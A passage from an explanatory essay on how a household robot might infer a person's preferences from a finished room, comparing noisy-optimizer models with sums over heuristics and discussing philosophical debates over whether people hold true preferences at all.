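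The second test is the most relevant to a household robot, but it has the least evidence from real people. Even the promising result for planning-limited models comes from puzzles with three or five possible goals. Researchers can collect more evidence without a new theory by assigning people a goal and hiding it from the algorithm.

### The case for keeping the noisy optimizer

The noisy optimizer predicts choices better than its reputation suggests. With a learned utility function, it predicted the majority's choice in 81.4 percent of Peterson and colleagues' gambles, only 3.4 percentage points below an unconstrained neural network. Its formula is simple, and a robot that has seen one room couldn't estimate a much more complex one. Its assumptions are also easy to state, so a programmer can work out when they are likely to fail.

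The robot can apply the noisy optimizer to any task for which it can work out the value of each action. Skalse and Abate showed that, with enough data, the noisy optimizer also tolerates many kinds of random error. A toolbox needs a list of rules for every kind of task, and nobody has written one for kitchens. Adding a wrong rule could also do harm, because the robot would ignore good evidence whenever Alice's careful choices happened to look like a habit.

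In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' simulations, one version of the noisy optimizer ranked the right goal first more often than a model of limited planning did, although the simulated people's planning was in fact limited. People also interpret each other's choices in much the same way, as noisy attempts to get what they want. A robot that makes this assumption will tend to make mistakes that its owner can understand and correct, as she could if a guest put the pans in the wrong cupboard.

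These are good reasons to start with the noisy optimizer, especially where people have compared their options and mistakes are easy to undo. They are weaker when one rule produces the same mistake every time. The gamble experiments also showed people both options, whereas a finished shelf doesn't show a robot whether Alice ever considered a second slot.

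## How could heuristics be built into inference from a state?

A robot that can't tell whether Alice ever considered a second slot doesn't have to settle on one answer. It can consider several ways she might have chosen and give each one a probability. RLSP already adds up the probabilities of every history that could have led to the room, but it assumes noisy optimization in all of them. A more general likelihood would add up over heuristics as well:

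P(state | reward, setting) = Σ over h of P(h | setting) × P(state | reward, h, setting)

Here h is a way of choosing, such as taking the first slot, satisficing, or comparing every slot like a noisy optimizer. The cautious robot that gave half its prior to each of two human models used a two-term version of this formula.

No published method seems to apply such a sum to a single state, so the formula is an untested proposal. The closest method, by Kim and colleagues, mixes planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. But they all try to maximize reward. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) learns a shared goal and each person's strategy, which it represents as an extra reward. It mentions satisficing as another possible explanation for suboptimal behavior and leaves models of human decision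 making to future work.

### Where the numbers could come from

The setting is whatever affects how Alice chooses but isn't part of what she wants. It includes the number of slots, the order she reaches them in, what she can see, and whether she is in a hurry.

P(h | setting) is the share of people who would use heuristic h in that setting. Records sometimes give a rough figure. For example, probably at most 64 percent of Huberman and Jiang's new savers with two funds follow an even-split rule, since some of those who split their money evenly may have wanted an even split. For kitchens, researchers would have to film people putting away groceries. Theories of how people select strategies could then help adjust the figures for unfilmed kitchens. If Alice's choice of heuristic depends on what she cares about, the term becomes P(h | reward, setting).

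P(state | reward, h, setting) is the probability that someone who wants that reward and follows h would leave the room in this state. This probability is the same whatever she wants if she follows the first-slot rule, but for other rules it depends on what she wants. Suppose a satisficer always accepts the slot she prefers, and there is a 60 percent chance that the other slot is also good enough for her jars. Three near jars then have a probability of 1 if she prefers near and 0.6 if she prefers far. A robot that knew she was satisficing would assign a probability of 1 / 1.6, or 62.5 percent, to her preferring near.

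### Simulating the rules

A real kitchen has too many possible histories to list. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) developed a method that avoids listing every history when an observer sees only a summary of what someone did. In their example, an observer knows how long a commute takes and wants to infer what scenery the commuter likes. Shah and colleagues describe RLSP as an instance of the same problem, since the final state of a room is also a summary of what happened there.

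With heuristics included, the procedure would be:

1. Take a candidate reward function and draw a heuristic according to P(h | setting).
2. Simulate someone who has that reward function and follows that heuristic until the robot arrives.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the simulated room matches the real one.

In the jar example, 1,000 runs for each preference would produce three near jars about 842 times if Alice prefers near and 501 times if she prefers far. The robot's belief that she prefers near is then 842 / (842 + 501), or 63 percent, the same as before.

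Exact matches become rare as a room fills up. Thirty objects that could each go in any of 20 places have about 10³⁹ arrangements. For such cases, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski use approximate Bayesian computation, which counts a run if its result is close enough to the observation. A programmer has to define "close enough", and a poor definition can discard the evidence. If the robot compares only the number of jars on each shelf, it can't learn anything about near and far slots.

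Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested their methods on simulated people crossing grids with different kinds of terrain. The observer saw only where each walk began and how many steps it took. On grids small enough to run both methods, the approximate methods still recovered the terrain preferences about as accurately as the exact calculation.

They also fitted a model to data from real people searching computer menus, using only how long each search took and whether the item was there. When the item was in the menu, the fitted model predicted an average time of 980 milliseconds, and people took 970. But it predicted 3.1 eye movements per search, while people made 2.2. A simulation can therefore match summary data such as search times and still get the process wrong, which is a serious risk when a finished room is the only evidence.

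These methods need only a program that generates behavior, so a programmer can replace the optimizer with a heuristic. That may save time, because simulating someone who takes the first slot requires no planning.

### A second kitchen

Three near jars left the cautious robot 63 percent sure that Alice prefers near slots, and more jars on the same shelves wouldn't have helped. Suppose she has a second kitchen. Near and far are measured from the stove, but she enters this kitchen from the other side, so she reaches the far slot first. The robot finds one jar there.

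If the jar is in the near slot, Alice can't be following the first-slot rule, and that term drops out:

- ½ × 0.683 × 0.881 + ½ × 1 × 0 = 0.301 if she prefers near
- ½ × 0.0017 × 0.119 + ½ × 1 × 0 = 0.0001 if she prefers far

The robot's belief that she prefers near jumps to 99.97 percent. If the jar is in the far slot instead, the rule predicted it:

- ½ × 0.683 × 0.119 + ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.541 if she prefers near
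- ½ × 0.0017 × 0.881 + ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.501 if she prefers far

The robot's belief falls to 52 percent, so it has almost no idea where she would like the jars. It does have a good idea of how she puts them away, because the probability that she follows the rule has risen from 75 to 96 percent.

The first of these results depends on two assumptions, that the rule has no exceptions and that Alice chooses in the same way in both kitchens. Relaxing either one weakens it:

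| Assumption | Belief that she prefers near, if the new jar is near | If the new jar is far |
|---|---|---|
| Same way of choosing in both kitchens, no exceptions to the rule | 99.97% | 52% |
| Same way of choosing, but rule-followers slip one time in 20 | 94% | 52% |
| Fresh even chance of following the rule in each kitchen, no exceptions | 93% | 50% |

Before it looks, the robot should expect a jar in the second kitchen to reduce its uncertainty about her preference roughly ten times as much as a fourth jar in the first. Varied settings help separate a rule from a preference because in some settings the two predict different choices. They can also help a robot that models Alice only as a noisy optimizer. If she follows the rule and puts three jars in the far slots of the second kitchen, the evidence from the two kitchens cancels out, and that robot's belief drops from 99.8 percent back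 to 50 percent.

### Choosing where to look

A robot that can influence which environments it sees could look for the most informative ones. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner that picks the environments in which it watches someone. If the person is a perfect optimizer and the learner can design any environment, it needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments to learn her reward function up to its units, though it can't rule out that she wants nothing. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that for noisy optimizers, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

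Villin and colleagues tested their learner, which needed fewer demonstrations because it chose its environments, on sets of 100 random mazes. It often chose mazes where the person couldn't reach any goal. Her random wandering there showed that she didn't care about anything else within reach. In another test, all the environments revealed the same thing about the reward, so choosing among them didn't help, much like looking at more shelves in Alice's first kitchen.

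These results assume an optimizer, so the chosen environments distinguish one reward function from another. To distinguish a reward function from a rule, the robot would have to choose settings where its candidate heuristics lead to different behavior, and such settings may not always exist. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who learns which option works best but misperceives some outcomes. If an option succeeds 80 percent of the time and she overlooks a quarter of its successes, she will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 60 percent of the time, so nobody who sees only her choices can tell the two apart.

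Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer can detect a strong enough confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while someone with the bias explains the failures away and continues. The test would be unpleasant to run in someone's home, and it doesn't work on the person who overlooks successes, because she sees failures correctly.

### Evidence beyond the finished room

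Alice's reaction to a change can reveal more about what she wants than the arrangement she left does. If the robot moves a jar to the far slot and she moves it back, the first-slot rule doesn't explain why she did so. If she leaves it there, she may like the new place or may not have noticed the change.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, use the rearrangement of objects as deliberate feedback. When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, they also change its distance from the table edge and the length of its path, so the robot can't tell which change mattered. Ngui and colleagues instead replay the same arm movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. In one test with a cup next to the laptop, no system could learn that only the laptop mattered when the arm was corrected, but one did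 when the laptop was moved. The researchers made these edits themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the method.

Effort also helps separate the candidates. Someone who takes the first free slot has no reason to shift two heavy pans to reach another one. But some people follow rules that take effort, such as turning every label to face the front.

If the robot is present while Alice works, it can time her choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) use the finding that people tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost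 no information about the size of the difference, while the response time contained a little. However, the task tested perception rather than preference, and it had a right answer.

A fast choice may reflect a habit rather than a strong preference. Suppose Alice takes one second to use the first slot and ten to compare them all. If she puts a jar in the near slot after ten seconds, she was probably comparing, and a robot that started with even odds should be 88 percent sure that she prefers near. If she does it in one second, the robot should stay at 50 percent. The usual reading, that faster choices show stronger preferences, would make the robot more confident after the one-second choice. Response times may therefore be most useful for working out which heuristic she used. Her gaze could also help by showing whether she looked at the far slot.

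The robot could simply ask her. Her answers would be easier to interpret than her shelves, but people also take shortcuts when they answer questions. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

default + attention × difference in value

When people split evenly between two options, the options may be equally good or people may not have noticed the difference, and collecting more answers of the same kind can't show which. Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and people pick the better option more often than not in every pair. If they notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the differences in the other two pairs, the usual formula can rank B above A.

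Better questions avoid some of these problems. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people with false beliefs about what will happen next, such as someone who thinks she can walk through a wall and come out on the far side of the board. When she compares two short sequences of events, her false belief affects how she values the state where each one ends. If both end in the same state, the effect cancels out, and the algorithm learns her goal faster. For the same reason, the robot should ask Alice about two places for one jar, with everything else in the kitchen unchanged.

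### When the robot changes the setting

When a robot acts on what it infers Alice wants, it changes the setting in which she chooses. Economists deal with the same kind of change when they forecast the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that researchers couldn't learn from past data what a cut would do. The researchers inferred people's preferences from their behavior under the old tax and simulated their choices under others. They concluded that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would make most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. Such a forecast relies on people pursuing the same goals in much the same way after the change.

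A heuristic fitted to one setting can fail in two ways when a robot alters that setting. Alice may keep using a rule that no longer suits her. For example, if the robot reorganizes the kitchen so that the first slot she reaches is above the oven, she may still put her spices there and ruin them. Or she may switch to a rule the robot has never seen her use.

The robot may also mistake its own influence for a person's preference. A few savers divide their money evenly across every fund they are offered. If one of them is offered one stock fund and one bond fund, she puts half her money in stocks. A robot adviser that takes this for a considered choice adds a second stock fund to give her more variety, and her share in stocks rises to 67 percent. The adviser concludes that she likes stocks and adds a third, which raises the share to 75 percent. Each increase looks like more evidence that she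 likes stocks, though her wishes haven't changed.

The formula can allow for this if the robot counts its own changes as part of the setting. An even-split rule predicts all three portfolios, unlike a fixed taste for stocks. The robot should also record how things were before it intervened, and prefer changes that Alice can easily undo.

### A test with assigned goals

Researchers could test the formula as they test other human models, by assigning people goals. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *CRED*. They told 25 participants what to care about, such as keeping a robot arm from passing over electronics, and then asked which of two robot movements they preferred. CRED varies the surroundings to find those in which people with different goals would answer differently. After six questions, the inferred rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the assigned ones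 in the tabletop task and 0.78 in a delivery task. A method that chose its surroundings at random reached 0.75 and 0.57.

In a kitchen experiment, each participant could put away the same 20 objects in two layouts that differ in which slots they reach first. Half would arrange the kitchen for a busy cook and half for a child, and participants would earn a bonus for serving their assigned goal well. Some would have plenty of time and others very little, since time pressure should make simple rules more common. The researchers would record every movement but give the algorithms only the finished kitchens. A separate group of participants would supply the estimates of P(h | setting).

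The study would mainly compare the noisy optimizer with the sum over heuristics, scored by log loss. If the proposal is right, the sum should be less overconfident after one kitchen and improve more with the second. The recordings would show whether the sum had identified the right heuristics. A third layout, rearranged by a robot, would test how well each method works in a changed setting. If the noisy optimizer did just as well throughout, there would be little reason to add heuristics. With 100 participants, an accuracy of 75 percent in identifying goals would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so the study could detect only fairly large differences in accuracy.

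Participants might also think harder about an assigned goal in a laboratory than they do about their own kitchens. The experiment would then understate how much people rely on habit at home.

### What the method costs

Ten heuristics in five kinds of setting require 45 probabilities, not counting thresholds and slips. Testing 100 candidate reward functions with 1,000 simulations of each heuristic takes a million simulated pasts. A programmer can reduce both numbers by listing fewer heuristics, but that requires assuming more about people.

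The conclusions are also weaker. If Alice did compare the slots in her first kitchen, the robot that assumed noisy optimization was right to be 99.8 percent sure. The cautious robot, at only 63 percent, would interrupt her with an unnecessary question.

The most serious problem is that the answer depends on which heuristics are on the list. Suppose Alice got used to near slots in her first kitchen and now uses them everywhere, regardless of what she prefers. A near jar in the second kitchen rules out the first-slot rule but fits this habit perfectly. If the robot had given the habit a third of its prior and split the rest equally between the other two ways of choosing, the near jar would leave it 62 percent sure that she prefers near slots, instead of 99.97 percent. Even a 5 percent prior on the habit would lower its confidence to 87 percent.

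The robot could reserve that 5 percent for rules that nobody has thought of. If it assumes that an unknown rule is equally likely to put each jar in either slot, its belief stays at 99 percent, because such a rule would rarely produce four near jars. But people's habits aren't random, and a habit that misleads the robot will fit everything the robot has seen.

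## Is there always a goal behind a heuristic?

All the methods described so far assume that Alice wants something definite before she picks up a jar. The sum over heuristics allows for many ways of choosing, but every term still contains a reward function. Alice may not care about slots. Suppose the cautious robot, which gives half its prior to the first-slot rule, starts out thinking it equally likely that she prefers near slots, prefers far slots or is indifferent. After seeing three near jars, it puts the probability that she prefers near slots at 44 percent, that she is indifferent at 30 percent and that she prefers far slots at 26 percent.

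Even this robot assumes that one of the three is true. Perhaps Alice has no opinion until the robot asks, and would say "near" if it asked while she was cooking and "far" if it asked while she was wiping the shelves. In that case more jars can't help, because she has no existing opinion for the robot to find out. The proposed experiment with assigned goals couldn't show how often this happens, since the experimenters would supply the goals.

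### A rational agent in a faulty shell

Economists face the same problem when they try to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. One common approach is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and use that as the standard. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. A robot that looks for the reward function behind a heuristic does something very similar.

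Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell, but nobody explains how the agent inside arrives at its preferences. In an experiment they use as an example, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Being told that you own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, so something seems irrational, but that doesn't tell us which price is the mistake.

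Their main argument is about a man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find his "true" preference, we are supposed to imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that these facts don't settle which is better overall. He also feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front, and if his reasons don't favor either option, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that pull. If we insist that a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner can invent a ranking, but it won't be a preference Joe already had.

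Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and people often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. These tariffs can be ranked objectively because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. A few choices in a kitchen are similar. If two slots differ only in how far Alice has to reach, the robot can safely assume she would rather reach less. But there is no objective ranking for whether she should keep the spices by color or by cuisine.

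A rule can also be workable without any preference behind it. Infante and colleagues describe someone who never trades what she has. She would keep a mug if she had a mug and a pen if she had a pen, so no fixed ranking of goods could produce her choices. But her refusal to trade also means nobody can exploit her through a series of bad trades. An employee who always keeps the default pension plan is somewhat like her.

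### What the economists reply

Hausman replies that we can sometimes identify a purified preference from ordinary facts about a person. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it seems fair to say that he would rather have the fruit. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that regret depends on the setting too. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but when he is hungry in the cafeteria and can't afford the cake, he might equally regret having to eat the fruit. To say which regret reflects his true preference, we would already need to know the correct way to weigh health against small pleasures.

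Bernheim largely gives up on true preferences. He thinks it more likely that people combine the many things they care about only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that they may weigh them differently each time. He still distinguishes direct judgments, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about ways of getting them. His example is Norma, who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in the yellow box, but it contains pears and the red one contains apples. Her indirect judgment about the boxes is mistaken, though her direct judgment about fruit is not.

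On this view, an analyst can discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding but must accept any inconsistency among the rest. If someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is asked, Bernheim concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, thinks this version survives the criticism, unlike those that look for a complete hidden ranking. If the ranking exists in people's heads, every inconsistent choice goes against the person's own better judgment, which is implausible. If it is only what they would want under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what they want now. Someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to take away an ignorant person's books. Thoma suggests starting instead from people's desires about features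 of the options, such as taste, cost and healthiness. These desires are real but often too vague to rank every option, so someone whose choice depends on the context hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

This seems the best answer to the criticism, and it leaves the robot with something to infer. The robot could learn that Alice likes things within reach and likes related things together without assuming, as RLSP does by using weights, that she trades one off against the other at a fixed rate.

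### Do people make up preferences as they go?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from a series of experiments on gambles, which Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
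| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players chose the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the long shot. An observer would infer from these players' choices that they preferred the safer bet, but from their prices that they preferred the long shot.

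The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed 13 objections, offered special incentives, and addressed the worry that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals remained. Later work traced most of them to people pricing the long shot too high relative to their choices. Naming a price in dollars seems to draw attention to the dollars on offer. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week of free films, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

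Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. These people may have had real preferences all along and needed practice to express them, or they may have learned from the market to be consistent, whatever preferences they settled on.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They think people construct preferences for unfamiliar things and develop stable ones with experience. To start with something unfamiliar, they played 84 students annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and how many points the student earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions, some also heard the noises, and others chose between pairs and then heard the one they had picked. Preferences stabilized fastest among students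 whose choices involved trade-offs. They stabilized more slowly when the choices were easy because one noise was as loud and as long as the other but earned more points. In two further studies, making a choice and making repeated choices also increased stability.

Alice has probably used her kitchen for longer than those students listened to noises, so she may well have stable preferences about it. A robot should be less confident of this for someone who moved in last week. But a stable preference need not have come before the rule. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak. Alice may have put the jars in the near slots because she reached those first, and grown to like them there. The robot would then be right that she prefers the near slots, even though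 that preference didn't guide her when she filled them.

### The parent who divides everything equally

Sometimes the rule itself may be what a person values. Suppose a parent has $300 to give to three children and puts $100 in each of three envelopes. One child needs $160 for a school trip, so giving that child $160 and the others $70 each would do 10 units more good, leaving equality aside. A robot finds the envelopes. It could explain them in at least two ways:

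- Working out who needs what would cost the parent 15 units of effort, so splitting the money equally saves more than it loses.
- The parent values treating the children equally at 15 units, so an equal split is better even if the calculation is free.

The envelopes look the same in both cases, but the robot should help differently. In the first case, it can do the calculation itself and leave the parent 10 units better off. In the second, giving the children unequal amounts gains 10 units and loses 15. If the robot treats the equal split as a heuristic and corrects for it, it removes the equality the parent cared about. This difficulty rarely arises with savers who divide their money evenly among funds, because people don't feel a duty to treat funds fairly.

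In Bernheim's distinction, equality is an end for one parent and a means for the other. The robot can't tell from the distinction alone which parent it has met, but more evidence might help. If the robot offers to work out the children's needs and the parent isn't interested, the parent probably isn't dividing the money equally just to save effort. The parent may still only want to avoid a quarrel, in which case they might divide the money differently if the children would never find out. Exceptions help too. A parent who buys glasses for the one child who needs them, and gives the others nothing to make up for it, doesn't value equal spending on everything, but may value equal pocket money or equal care.

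The parent may also have started splitting things equally to save trouble, but now think it would be wrong to stop. If so, learning how the rule began would mislead the robot about what the parent values today.

### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers rely too heavily on preferences. A preference is only a ranking of one thing above another. It leaves out the person's reasons, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation. Those reasons involve concepts like honesty, health or beauty, which both describe and evaluate things. In the parent's case the concept is fairness, and the robot needs some understanding of it to infer the purchase of one pair of glasses from three equal envelopes.

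They propose modeling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately by each value she holds, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then acts. The second stage may fail. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one country should make her prefer it, and it may not. A reward function gives every state a number, so it cannot represent options that she is unable to compare.

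History is also hard to capture in a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward for each state can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless the state includes a record of the promise. This is especially a problem for a robot that sees only a single state. Suppose a parent buys one child a new bicycle, and not the other, because the other child had a turn last year. The parent is being fair, but the robot could mistake this for favoritism.

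They still accept rewards for narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to trade off their values. A reward function for loading a dishwasher, for example, may be perfectly adequate. They suggest that an assistant with a wider role should aim at the standards of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences. A good assistant doesn't rearrange the envelopes, but it still has to know a fair amount about what the parent wants, so the proposal changes how the robot uses its inferences more than it removes the need for them.

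de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about inference. He argues that people's values are connected, because they want many things as a means to others. We can therefore infer values that nobody has ever shown in their behavior. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

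V(o) = r(o) + Σ over other outcomes of Impact(o, outcome)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact is how much she expects o to change the prospects of other things she values. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine. If having flu is 100 units worse than not having it, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 percent, being vaccinated is worth 6 units to her even if r is zero. Ordinary IRL might assign a reward to being vaccinated in itself. That reward would not reflect that she wants to avoid flu, or that the vaccine would be worth nothing to her if she were already immune.

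With the same formula, we can ask precisely whether the parent's equal shares have a high r or matter only through their impact on quarrels and effort. Separating the two improves on a single weight for equality, but we can infer only the total from the envelopes. The formula also requires the most basic values to be stable. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for something as how she would judge it if she encountered it, but the casino players judged the same bet differently depending on what they had to do with it. His approach should work best where values are least in dispute, as with scorpions and flu.

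### Recover, respect or ask?

These positions give a robot different advice about an arrangement it finds:

| Position | What may lie behind the arrangement | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference purification | A consistent preference, distorted by mistakes | Recover the preference and act on it |
| Infante and colleagues | Possibly only what caught the person's attention | Respect the choice, except where one option is plainly better |
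| Bernheim and Thoma | Desires that rank some options but not others | Correct misunderstandings and leave the rest open |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Several values, weighed for the occasion | Act as a good assistant would, and not fill in missing trade-offs |
| de Font-Reaulx | Means to deeper ends | Recover the ends and infer other wishes from them |

Sugden goes beyond respecting individual choices and argues that people's opportunities matter more fundamentally than their welfare. A robot following this view would try to add to Alice's options without removing any, for instance by clearing a second shelf and leaving the first as it was. This approach is safe but of limited use, because most rearrangements make one thing easier to reach and another harder.

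The robot could ask people what they want, and Thoma notes that evidence of a mistake is hard to get without talking to the person. But if preferences form when someone asks about them, asking helps create the answer, which is why Kanwal and Tran describe it as an intervention. Joe will also give different answers at the mirror and in the cafeteria. The robot should still ask, but carefully. An answer that Alice makes up on the spot can still be a good decision about her own kitchen, provided the robot hasn't steered her toward it. But the robot shouldn't record that answer as a permanent fact about her.

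On all of these views, following a heuristic isn't in itself a mistake, so even someone who believes in purified preferences needs more evidence before correcting it. They also all imply that giving people relevant facts is safer than acting on their behalf, because it helps those who have misunderstood something and doesn't interfere with those who meant what they did. For example, the robot that finds the three envelopes can mention that the school trip costs $160 and leave the money where it is. The hope that enough data will always reveal the right reward function, however, depends on there being one, which only some of these views accept.
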